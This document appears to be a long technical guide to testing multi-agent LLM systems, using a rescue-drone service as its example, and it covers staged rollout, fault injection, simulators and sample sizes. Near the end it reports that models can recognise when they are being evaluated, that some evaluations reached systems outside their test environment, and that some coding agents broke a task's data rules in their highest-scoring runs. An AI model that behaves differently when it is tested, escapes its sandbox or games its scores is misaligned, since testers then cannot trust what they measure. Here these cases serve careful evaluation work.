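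The 14 kinds of failure fell into three groups. Some came from the system's design, such as unclear roles or missing constraints. Others came from misalignment between agents, such as misunderstandings or conflicting information. The rest came from missing or inadequate checks on the output.

Only the misalignment failures require at least two agents by definition. A careful reader of the agents' instructions might notice an unclear role before running the system, and a diagram of the system would show that nobody checks the final answer. The study therefore doesn't rule out that simpler checks would have caught some of these failures, and it wasn't designed to compare component tests with tests of the whole. Changes to the design raised task success by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another, which suggests that the arrangement of the agents caused some of the failures.

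The models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old, so their failure rates shouldn't be applied to current models. The classification of 14 failures may last longer, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a team can't tell from its own design which of them to expect. The team still has to run an exercise to find out, though it can use the list to decide what to look for.

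### The same model in different frameworks

The remaining way an assembly can fail is through its configuration. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) compared nine frameworks. Most of its experiments kept the model the same and varied one aspect of the framework at a time, such as how it stores memories or which agents can exchange messages.

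To measure the delay a framework adds, the researchers asked the model "What is 2+2?" 50 times in each setup. The model took a median of 495 milliseconds on its own, 548 milliseconds inside the LangGraph framework and 30.6 seconds inside the Concordia framework. At Concordia's speed, 20 requests in a row would use up the drone service's ten minutes, and a test of the model alone would not reveal this delay. The researchers also wrote a minimal program with the same basic design as Concordia. It took 522 milliseconds, so the delay came from Concordia's implementation rather than its basic design.

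Asking the model to write a plan before answering could also raise accuracy by 15.7 percentage points or lower it by 32.3. The large losses occurred when the framework required a fixed format for the plan and the model got it wrong, even though its reasoning was no worse. On tasks that required many agents to work together, success fell from above 90% to below 30% when the pattern of connections between them didn't suit the task.

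A small difference in wording could also determine whether the system worked at all. In a trip-planning task, GPT-4o-mini ignored a search tool and produced no valid plan when the instruction described the tool as optional. When the instruction named the tool as the way to find prices, the model used it and finished the task. Opus 5 used the tool under both instructions. Testing GPT-4o-mini with the second wording would therefore provide little evidence about how an assembled system that uses the first would perform.

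None of the frameworks that Orogat and colleagues tested let an agent revise or remove what it had stored. When later information contradicted earlier facts and a question required combining several facts, every memory design scored below 5 out of 100. An agent that passed a test with an empty memory might therefore fail once its stored facts are out of date, for example by telling rescuers to use a path that closed last week.

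To save money, the researchers ran most configurations only once. They ran the delay test 50 times and repeated the planning test five times on four models. A gap of 60 points is unlikely to be chance, but a gap of a few points in a single run could be. The title also overstates what most of the experiments show, because they kept the model fixed and so couldn't measure how much the model matters. Richard and colleagues cite this work and another study for the claim that the choice of framework affects performance about as much as the choice of model. These experiments support the more modest claim that a model's own score does not predict its score in every framework.

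### Gains too small to measure

If component tests can't settle whether a system still performs its mission, tests of the whole system may not settle it either, because their results may vary too much. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared three versions of a multi-agent system, one of them without coordination. They ran the versions on matching tasks under two random seeds, which gave 200 pairs of results for each comparison.

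In one comparison of 200 pairs, only the version without coordination succeeded in 34, only the coordinated version succeeded in 24, and the two had the same result in 142. The outcomes therefore differed in 29% of pairs, but most of these differences cancelled out, and the success rate was five percentage points higher without coordination (confidence interval −2 to +12). After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the three comparisons was statistically significant.

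Results from single seeds were even less reliable. The gaps ranged from −3 to +18 points, and the largest did not recur with the other seed. The researchers admit that their earlier figure of 10–18 points, based on one seed, was too precise. They now say that chance may account for differences of up to about 15 points in their setting, which is more than the gains many designers of coordination methods report. Richard and colleagues cite the researchers' count, in which seven in ten such methods had reported gains below that level.

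That threshold depends on the tasks and the number of trials. With four times as many pairs, the confidence interval would be about half as wide. A reported gain below the threshold may be real but unproven. The same uncertainty applies to losses. An assembly could lose ten points when the weather changes, and a team preparing a release could miss the loss if it ran only a small test.

Other researchers have studied whether adding agents helps at all. *PACE* (2026) gathers nine studies that compare multi-agent frameworks with simpler methods, including asking a single model several times and taking the most common answer. It compares each difference with what would be expected from chance, and notes whether the testers were independent of the framework's creators. A multi-agent system designed by human experts won all three of its comparisons on one benchmark, so the approach can work. But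 *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a 2026 study in which single agents with the same tools and information often did as well or better at much lower cost. Using one agent where it can do the job avoids the extra expense and many of the composition problems.

### What component tests can still support

Component tests are still useful. Lanus and colleagues recommend testing throughout development because it finds flaws early, when they are easier to correct. Component tests also help when the whole system fails. Engineers can trace the failure down through the subsystems to the component that caused it, which is much easier if they have a record of how each component behaved alone.

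A poor result in a component test is stronger evidence about the whole system than a good one. If the detector finds only 70% of walkers in stored snow pictures, and those pictures resemble what the drone will see, a service that relies on a single pass can't succeed in more than 70% of snowy searches. The team can fix the detector before making any test flights. A score of 98% doesn't show that the service will succeed, because other components can still fail. If the coordinator orders another pass from a different angle, the service may do better than 70%, because the detector gets a second chance to find the walker.

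Good results from testing a part can support narrower claims. A desk test can show that the position software is accurate to five metres on slopes up to 40 degrees if the terrain map is correct, though it can't show that the winter service finds walkers. Ordinary software can then check during each search that the slope is within that range. As long as the slope passes this check, the claim also holds in the assembled system, because the position software's calculation doesn't depend on where its inputs come from.

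The same approach works less well for the agent. A program can reject a report with no coordinates, but Richard and colleagues note that checks at each handover miss content that has the right structure but the wrong meaning. A report that mistakes a rock for a walker would pass such a check because it has coordinates, a time and a picture. So the group asks testers to establish confidence again for the assembled system, even when an agent is confined to one defined role. It suggests running the same scenarios with different arrangements of agents, then comparing the results with those predicted from the component scores.

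The drone team predicts a success rate between 86.6% and 92.6% from desk tests of its four components, including tests with cluttered pictures. If the rate over enough flights falls inside that range, there is no sign of a fault in how the components fit together, though two errors could still cancel out. If the rate is 75%, the desk tests missed something, and the team can compare the saved messages with the component results to see where they differ.

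The desk results also help the team choose which conditions to fly in. Some flights should test the conditions where the detector or the agent did worst. Others should test conditions where every component did well, because a failure there would be the clearest sign of a fault found only in the assembled service.

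## Running the exercises in stages

Working up to the mountain flights in stages wastes less effort, because each stage adds one source of trouble to an arrangement that already works. If the drone team went straight from its desk results to flying on the mountain and a search failed, any of seven steps might be the cause, and a volunteer would have lain in the snow for little information. The Korean evaluators of 1999 also worked up in stages over their nine days.

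### Six stages from the desk to the mountain

The team writes down the entry and exit conditions for each stage before starting. Otherwise a stage tends to end when its allotted time runs out.

| Stage | Entry condition | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated component | Fixed version; test data its developers have not seen | Results for every declared condition, all above the minimum |
| Joined pairs | Both components have passed alone | Each handover has carried its full range of values with the meaning intact |
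| Full chain in simulation | All pairs have passed; the simulator agrees with real flights where the team has both | Mission threshold met in every declared condition; no unexplained failures |
| Parallel running | Reports cannot reach the rescue party except through a duty officer | Threshold met on real searches with a known outcome |
| Supervised live use | Crews have rehearsed the fallback; a supervisor can stop the service | Threshold met when every correction by the supervisor counts as a failure |
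| Limited release | A named authority has approved restricted use | Threshold still met as the service grows |

In component tests, the team changes only the inputs. It gives the detector stored pictures taken at dusk, at night and in falling snow, and records each output, its confidence score and the time it took. The minimum score is 90%, the same as for the whole service. These tests can't show how a component handles another component's mistakes.

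Testing components in joined pairs introduces those mistakes. The agent now receives the detector's real output, including pictures full of marked rocks, and the team adds extreme values, empty messages and mismatched software versions. The team saves every message as sent and as received, and a person compares the meaning of the two versions for a sample of messages. Testing in pairs can't reveal a fault that occurs only when three components interact, or a queue that forms only when the whole service is busy.

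To test the full chain, the team flies simulated drones over a digital copy of the mountains while the real planner, detector, agent and ground station run as usual. The team can run 20 searches at once, at night and in snow, and it knows where every simulated walker is. It records every handover and the random seed of each run. The results don't cover anything the simulator leaves out.

In *parallel running*, often called shadow mode, the new system works on real cases alongside the existing service, but nobody acts on its results. Ground parties search as they do now. A drone flies over the same area and reports to a second coordinator, who cannot contact the rescuers. The team does not introduce changes deliberately, because the weather and the callers already vary from case to case. It records each report, its time and where the ground party found the walker.

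This arrangement raises an ethical problem if the drone finds the walker first. Leaving a person in the snow to protect an experiment would be wrong, so a duty officer sees every report and may pass it on. If the officer does, the team scores the search as it stood at that moment. Parallel running also can't show what would have happened if rescuers had acted on a wrong report. And if nobody finds the walker, the team can't tell whether the drone missed someone.

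During supervised live use, rescuers act on each report after an experienced supervisor checks it. The team introduces no faults into a real search. Between calls, it hides volunteers at surveyed positions and orders searches without telling the coordinators that these are exercises. It records every correction the supervisor makes. Suppose 96 of 100 searches succeed, but eight of those needed a correction. Without the supervisor, 88 would have succeeded and the service would have missed its threshold. This stage can't show how carefully coordinators will work once the supervisor is gone.

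In limited release, the system runs without the supervisor, at first in one valley. The team then deliberately increases the scale, adding valleys and crews while recording the same three mission measures. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends fielding in phases. It also advises testers to set performance thresholds that trigger intervention. If the first winter were mild, the team would still learn little about how the system performs in a hard one.

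A team may have to repeat earlier stages when a system changes. Conventional systems can pass from unit tests to integration and operational tests without going back, but *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) explains that this no longer works for systems that change between development and use. If the drone team retrains its detector during parallel running, it repeats the tests of the detector alone, the tests of pairs that include the detector, and the full simulation. The tests of the position software alone remain valid.

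### The Pentagon's four kinds of testing

The US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) divides the work differently, into four frameworks. Model testing examines the trained model and its data. Human systems integration covers trust, mental workload and other aspects of how people use the system. Systems integration tests whether the AI works within the larger system, covering functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility and security. Operational testing assesses performance in realistic missions.

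A team works on several of these four subjects of testing at once. According to the Department of Defense's summary of the frameworks, operational testing includes any test under realistic mission conditions and can begin during development. Human testing should also start early, with mock-ups. Before integration, testers should check that the rest of the system is stable and that the AI component has completed its own tests on realistic data, so that they don't have to guess when they adjust the component.

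The human framework adds the most to the drone team's plan. Under it, testers should judge the quality of training with representative users, not with engineers, contractors or "golden" crews picked for their skill. They should not rely only on people's own reports to measure situational awareness, and they should measure workload at its peaks as well as on an ordinary day. They should also allow time for free play, in which participants depart from the script, because unexpected joint behaviour may appear only then. CDAO knew of no ready-made measure for such behaviour. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) had already called for actual operators to run end-to-end scenarios in a controlled setting before operational testing.

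CDAO presented the frameworks as a first step and promised more detailed guidance. The department's December 2024 manual set procedures for operational testing, and its February 2025 guidebook incorporated all four frameworks. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) orders a team led by CDAO's chief to develop a standardised assessment framework by June 2027, which may replace them. It also orders the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The new framework must include performance standards, documentation and test procedures for AI *models*. The list of requirements doesn't mention the people who use the models or the integration of components, so the new framework could be narrower than the old ones.

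Guidance of this kind is also mostly optional. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the department's binding test policies for the two routes accounting for most weapons spending largely lacked early involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing and continuing feedback from users. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense told the operational test office to drop functions that the law doesn't require and to cut civilian staff. A memorandum in November called for less test oversight. The published method therefore involves more testing than the policies require, while the office that would check the work is shrinking.

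### Scripts, baselines and recordings

A script fixes what happens and when, so the team can compare two runs. In one of the drone team's scripts, the order to search arrives at minute zero, snow starts at minute two, the link drops at minute four and three more searches open at minute five. The team first runs the script without the snow, the lost link or the extra searches, to set a baseline. It leaves all the test equipment connected during that run, because equipment that intercepts messages can itself delay them.

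The team raises the load by opening more searches until reports start missing the ten-minute limit. The software and the coordinator may reach their limits at different loads, so the team tests each separately before testing them together. If the software can handle 30 searches and a coordinator can handle eight, faster servers won't raise the combined limit.

Recording every handover also makes *replay* possible. Engineers can feed the recorded messages to a new version of the agent and compare its reports with the original ones. Replay takes little effort and uses real inputs, but it works only when the new version would have received the same inputs. A new route planner, for example, would have sent the drone along a different path, and the recording has no pictures from that path.

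### Causing failures on purpose

*Fault injection* means causing a failure at a chosen point to see how the rest of the system responds. When engineers do this to live services, they call it chaos engineering, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to Netflix. At each handover, the drone team places a small program that can delay, drop or alter a message, or make a service unavailable. The team doesn't change the components on either side.

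A team can use incident records to choose its faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. This is better than guessing, but developers can report only the faults they notice, so the mix may contain too few wrong answers that look right. The study also varies how long a fault lasts. The drone team's agent can ask again if the weather service fails once, but if the service is down all night, repeated requests waste the ten minutes.

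The rate of faults needs care too. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives each eligible step a probability λ of a fault, from 0 to 0.5. If faults are independent, a task with *n* such steps has at least one with probability

1 − (1 − λ)^*n*.

At λ = 0.1, the chance of at least one fault is 27% for a three-step task and 88% for a 20-step task. Long tasks will therefore look more fragile even if the agent handles each fault equally well. The study generates its faults from stored seeds, so testers can repeat a schedule exactly. The drone team runs the old and new detectors on the same schedule so that both face the same faults.

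### Wrong answers that look right

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared faults that produce an error message with one that doesn't. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in 1,920 trials. In three fault conditions, a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a renamed parameter, and the agent received an error. In the fourth, the call succeeded and returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number changed by 20–60%. Each fault occurred once and the tools then worked normally, so the agent always had a chance to recover.

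Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often they detected wrong values. A wrong value raised the rate by only 32 points over that baseline, about half as much as an error message did. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference.

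Kraishan counted a task as recovered if it ended in exactly the same state as the same model's run without a fault. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the recovery rate below that baseline, to 39.9%. A tester who expected fault-free runs to always match would have blamed the other faults for ordinary variation.

This scoring method penalises a different but equally good result and rewards a repeated mistake. The drone team can avoid this by scoring each run against its mission statement. The models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer the newest, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

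In more than a quarter of the trials meant to include a missing tool or a renamed parameter, the agent never called the affected tool, so the fault never took effect. Kraishan excluded these trials. Counting them as recoveries would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

### Altered messages between agents

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, applied the same technique to messages between agents. They ran 100 tasks in five domains, with three model configurations and three arrangements of agents (flat, sequential and hierarchical). Their program intercepted a message, then withheld, delayed, duplicated or changed it. In fault-free runs, messages passed through the same program unaltered. In more than 29,000 runs, 15,882 faults reached their target.

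The group injected faults into requests for action, observations returned by tools, and the handover of evidence to the agent that checks or decides. It left out the first instruction because a fault there could stop the work before any collaboration began.

Four fifths of the runs with a fault failed. How the agents were arranged mattered far more than which model they used. Under faults, flat systems completed 53.0% of tasks, sequential ones 3.3% and hierarchical ones 3.2%. On a common set of 1,408 cases with faults, switching to the flat arrangement turned 19.3–27.0% of the failures into successes, while switching the model did so for 0.2–4.5%.

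When evidence failed to arrive at the last point, flat systems did better by about 66 percentage points, but for faults at the two earlier points the arrangements differed by less than one percentage point. The flat systems did better mainly when the deciding agent could still get the evidence by another route. Testing only action requests would have shown little difference among the three arrangements.

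The finding applies directly to the drone service because the service is a chain. If the report loses its coordinates or the number of people, the coordinator has no other source for them. Showing the marked images beside the report would give the coordinator a second route to the same facts. But Zhou and colleagues found that this kind of recovery fails when one fault affects every route, and the drone's images and coordinates share a radio link. The team should therefore cut the link in the exercise as well as alter the report.

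Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% produced no immediate sign of trouble. The share rose to 76.2% when a message arrived in valid form but with part of its content missing. In the drone exercises, somebody must therefore compare each result with the walker's known position. The failure rates don't predict how often agents fail in service, because the researchers inserted the faults.

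An exercise can also test whether engineers would find the cause of a failure. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) pairs faulty and fault-free runs on the same inputs, with ten types of fault across five systems, to measure how well the records support a diagnosis. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks each injected fault in the execution record. Analysts need those marks, but the drone team hides them from one engineer, who has to find the fault from what the live service would have recorded.

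### Rehearsing the fallback

Under the written plan, the coordinator sends a ground party when the drone service fails. One command's written plan in 1999 included radios that failed, so the drone team tests its own plan by withdrawing the service without warning during an exercise. The team measures how long the coordinator takes to notice and how long the ground party takes to leave, and checks whether the party has the search area on paper.

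The rehearsal should last as long as a real outage might, because a crew that manages one manual search may struggle with five in a night. The crew also needs to practice returning to normal, since the restored agent may have no record of which searches they closed by hand. The Department of Defense asks operational testers to support ways of going back to an earlier version or a safer mode. The team tries this too, because an older detector may no longer be compatible with the current position software.

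### What simulators leave out

The Department of Defense manual requires testers to combine live equipment with simulation so that they can explore failures and degraded states safely. But two months later the department summarised CDAO's view that simulation was not yet ready for realistic mission testing of AI. A simulator validated for conventional systems would probably need to be validated again for AI.

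Both positions make sense if failures and successes in simulation count differently as evidence. If the simulated service fails, the team has a specific fault to look for on the mountain, but the service may succeed because the simulator left out the difficulty.

Suppose a walker appears in five pictures, and snow and terrain delay 30% of pictures too long to be useful. A simple simulator delays each picture independently, so all five are late in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of searches. On the mountain, a ridge may block the link for 30% of the flight. All five pictures are then late if they are taken during that stretch, which happens in about 30% of searches. The simulated and real links delay the same share of pictures on average, so checking the average would not reveal the difference.

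The team therefore repeats some real flights in the simulator and compares the results search by search. If different searches fail in the simulator than in the real flights, matching success rates are a coincidence. The simulator also needs its own version records, because an update to how it simulates snow can change the results even when the drone service stays the same.

### When the system can tell that it is a test

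A language model may pick up cues that separate a test from real use, such as invented names or an unusually tidy problem. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models and people both did better on records of agents at work than on chats.

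A model that can tell the difference when asked may not think about it otherwise, and may not behave differently if it does. But a tester can work out how much the result depends on this. Let *O* be the success rate in the exercise and *r* the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. In the worst case, it succeeds in every run that it recognises. If its behaviour in the other runs matches real use, the success rate in service is at least

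(*O* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

If a model succeeds in 95% of the exercise runs, the lower limit on its success rate in real use is 94% if it recognises a fifth of the runs as tests and 75% if it recognises four fifths. If it recognises 95% or more, the limit is zero. The score of 0.83 can't be used as *r*, because it measures how well a model sorts examples when asked to. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test gives only a minimum for *r*, since the model may recognise other tests without mentioning them.

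Parallel running has an advantage here because its inputs come from real searches. Replayed searches have some of the same advantage, as long as old dates don't reveal that they are replays. People recognise exercises too. A coordinator who knows that the walker is a volunteer may check reports more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift, or less carefully because nobody is in danger.

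### Keeping the exercise from causing harm

In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that some of their evaluations had reached systems outside the test environment. Testers therefore need to check that the environment is isolated before the exercise starts. This check is more important when the exercise withdraws a service, because a capable agent looks for another way to do its task, which may take it outside the test environment.

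The drone team isolates the exercise network rather than relying on instructions to the agent to stay inside it. The network can reach only a short list of services, and its passwords work nowhere else. Someone outside the team tries to reach the live dispatch system from the agent's position, and the exercise can't begin until that attempt fails. A separate monitor watches for outgoing traffic, and the person who can cut the connection has no stake in finishing the run. The same checks apply after every change to the test equipment, including the programs that inject faults.

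CNAS recommends that defence testers broaden their safety policies to reflect the particular risks of AI-enabled systems, partly to make testing more efficient. Lighter rules may suit a small drone flying over an empty hillside, but they would be a mistake for the agent that writes the drone's reports, because the harm an agent can do depends on what it is connected to, not on the size of the aircraft.

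Because the mountain is hazardous, volunteers carry a beacon and a radio, and a second crew knows their positions. If a real call comes in, the team stops the exercise and lands its drones to keep the air clear for a helicopter. After the exercise, the team restores the agent's memory from a copy it saved beforehand. Otherwise, a leftover report could lead the agent to send a rescue party to a place where a volunteer had been during the exercise.

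## How many trials are enough

Each stage of the drone team's exercises ends when the service meets its success threshold, so the team has to decide how many searches are enough to show this. The number depends on what the team wants to learn. Thirty flights may be enough to check whether the winter service succeeds in at least 90% of searches, but far too few to tell whether it does slightly worse than the summer service. To learn how much results vary under the same conditions, the team has to repeat one search many times, which tells it little about other searches.

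### Meeting a threshold

Suppose each search succeeds with probability *p* and no search affects another. The chance that *n* searches in a row succeed is then *p*^*n*. At a true rate of 90%, a run of 29 successes would happen only 4.7% of the time, so 29 successes out of 29 are good evidence that the true rate is higher. To support a success rate *R* with confidence *C*, the team needs enough failure-free searches to bring *R*^*n* down to 1 − *C* or less:

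*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

At 95% confidence, a service at or below the threshold passes the test at most one time in 20. This doesn't mean a service that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

| Success rate to support | Failure-free searches in one condition | Failure-free searches in nine conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 261 |
| 95% | 59 | 531 |
| 99% | 299 | 2,691 |

The last column applies when the claim must hold separately in each of the nine conditions in the team's covering array. Spreading 59 searches across all nine would take fewer searches but would measure only the overall success rate. A service that never fails in eight conditions and fails 40% of the time in the ninth has an overall success rate of 95.6%, but a coordinator on duty in the ninth condition needs to know the success rate there.

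The failure-free rule also rejects many good services. If the winter service succeeds in 96% of searches, it has only a 31% chance of completing 29 without a failure. The team can allow a few failures if it flies more searches. Passing any of the plans below supports a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Searches | Chance that a 96% service passes |
|---|---|---|
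| 0 | 29 | 31% |
| 1 | 46 | 45% |
| 2 | 61 | 56% |
| 5 | 103 | 77% |

The team must choose its plan before the first flight. If it discards each series that contains a failure and starts another, a service that succeeds in exactly 90% of trials has a 21% chance of passing within five series. Repairing the service between series justifies a new count, but if the repairs don't change the success rate, the chance of a false pass is still 21%.

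These counts also assume that the searches are a fair sample of those the service will face. Flights chosen to find failures are not a fair sample, so their success rate can't be used in the formula.

### Failures too rare to measure

For a small failure rate *F*, the rule simplifies to about 3 / *F* failure-free trials at 95% confidence. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the rule to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

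Showing an improvement takes much longer. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would need to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. More frequent failures are easier to measure. If the benchmark is 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough, and the same fleet could drive them in a month.

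The fleet of 100 cars was larger than any that Kalra and Paddock knew of. A fleet of 3,000 could cover the 275 million miles in five months, but a company with that many cars on public roads would already have deployed them. A major software update in the fourth month would also leave the company with little of the evidence it needs about the new version.

The drone team has the same problem with injuries. The team would need about 300,000 searches without an injury to show, from flights alone, that a drone hurts someone in fewer than one search in 100,000. It has to support that claim in other ways, for example by testing the rotor guards and forbidding low flight over people.

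### Comparing winter with summer

A comparison takes more trials than a threshold because both rates are uncertain. To distinguish a rate *p₁* from a rate *p₂*, the team needs about

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

searches in each condition, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to the usual two-sided 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, which is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 199 searches in each condition. Detecting the fall from 96% to 91% that the team considered when it set its threshold would take about 380 in each. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of searches, unless the success rates also change a great deal.

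Suppose the team has time for only 50 searches in each season, and 45 succeed in summer and 40 in winter. A standard test finds no significant difference (p = 0.16), but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from an improvement of 4 percentage points to a loss of 24. With this many searches, the test would miss a real fall from 90% to 80% about seven times in ten. A manager therefore can't conclude from this test that the system performs as well in winter as in summer.

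### Setting the largest acceptable loss

A *non-inferiority test* avoids this mistake by requiring the team to show that any loss is small. Before flying, the team sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept. It concludes that the loss from summer to winter is within the margin only if the whole confidence interval for that loss lies below the margin. Small trials tend to give wide intervals, so under this test they make release harder to justify instead of easier. With a margin of ten points, the 50 searches in each season would fail, because the interval extends to 24.

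If the service's true success rate is 90% in both seasons, the team needs about 142 searches in each season for an 80% chance of passing with a ten-point margin, and about 566 with a five-point margin. If the true rate is two points lower in winter, the five-point margin requires about 1,700 searches in each season, because the test has to distinguish a two-point loss from a five-point loss.

The margin should depend on how many extra failures the mission can tolerate. A five-point margin allows one more failed search in every 20, and the rescue service has to decide whether it can accept that. The team should set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it can always find one that the system passes. If each version is compared only with the last and may be five points worse, four updates could take the system from 96% to 76% without failing a comparison. The team therefore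 compares every version with the original summer record and keeps the 90% threshold as a separate condition.

Kalra and Paddock mention testing for non-inferiority as a way to reduce the miles needed. By their formula, a fleet that is actually 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to show that it is no more than 10% worse, compared with 11 billion to show that it is better. Even 5 billion miles is far too many to drive before release.

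### How much agents vary from run to run

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' results vary on 500 software-repair tasks. They tested every combination of three models, two *scaffolds* (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two randomness settings, running each combination ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

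The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs of the same combination. Setting the models to choose the most probable output each time did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and these small early differences led to different solutions. If a developer runs each version once and reports a gain of two or three points, the gain may therefore be due to chance.

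One of the agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. If every attempt at every task had had a 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved 88% of tasks at least once and under 1% all five times. Some tasks were therefore much easier for it than others, and it solved many on some attempts but not on others. Which figure matters depends on the mission. If a program can check each answer and there is time to retry, the 52.9% is relevant. The coordinator acts on one report within ten minutes, so the relevant figure is closer to 34.4%.

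The models in that experiment were far weaker than the strongest available in 2026, but newer agents' results also vary between runs. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on 107 planning and optimisation tasks. The agent solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 all three times. Of the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and one every time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, scores on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, even though every run started with the software in the same state.

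A steady average can hide inconsistent results on individual cases. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that one coding agent's overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100 across five runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Of the 32 cases, the agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. A user whose work resembles one of those 16 would get inconsistent results.

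Rabanser and colleagues have a measure for this. They ran each of their 165 general-assistance and 26 customer-service tasks five times per model, and calculated

*C* = (1 / *T*) Σ (2*p_t* − 1)²,

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p_t* the share of successful runs on task *t*. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low across all the models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but to carry them out in a different order.

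The measure distinguishes an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks from one that has a 60% chance of succeeding on every task. Developers can restrict the first agent to the tasks it succeeds on, but the second has no such tasks. A high score doesn't always mean an agent performs well, since one that always fails scores 1. Five runs also make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score about 0.2 on average rather than 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold for each set of tasks, so the results may differ with another.

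*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a single task in much greater depth. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the researchers scored the result on a million flights the agents never saw. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The researchers ran each of six pairings of an agent with a model 52 times. Scores within one pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparing two pairings on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28–44% of the time. A reliable comparison would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing.

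Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. A team should therefore check for violations before calculating an average. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement remained. More runs on the original year's flights would have made the estimate of the improvement for that year more precise, but would not have revealed this loss.

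### Runs that share a day

The calculations so far treat each trial as independent. Ten searches on the same day share the same snow, crew and condition of the radio link, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. For groups of *m* runs whose results have a correlation *ρ* within each group, the effective number of independent runs is

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With ten searches on each of ten days and a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same day, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 100 searches give about as much information as 36 independent ones. If the correlation were 0.5, they would give only about as much as 18.

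Adding searches to the same ten days soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 10 / 0.2 = 50 however many searches the team flies each day. Flying two searches on each of 50 days takes the same 100 flights but gives an effective number of 83. The team therefore spreads its flights over as many days, crews and valleys as it can. It also sets a cautious value for the correlation in advance, because ten days are too few to estimate it well.

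The same reasoning applies to repeated runs of an agent on a fixed set of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues ran each model five times on each of 26 customer-service tasks, for 130 runs per model, but repeating a task doesn't measure how the agent would do on a different one. If the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.6, the 130 runs would give as much information about performance on new tasks as about 38 independent runs. The problem is extreme for simulated searches, because any error in the simulator affects them all.

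Runs can also depend on each other through the agent's memory. If the drone team's agent remembers where it found yesterday's volunteer, today's success may partly result from yesterday's test. Restoring the saved memory before each run removes this link. If the team instead lets memory build up over a simulated winter, the whole winter counts as one group of related runs.

### Adding earlier evidence

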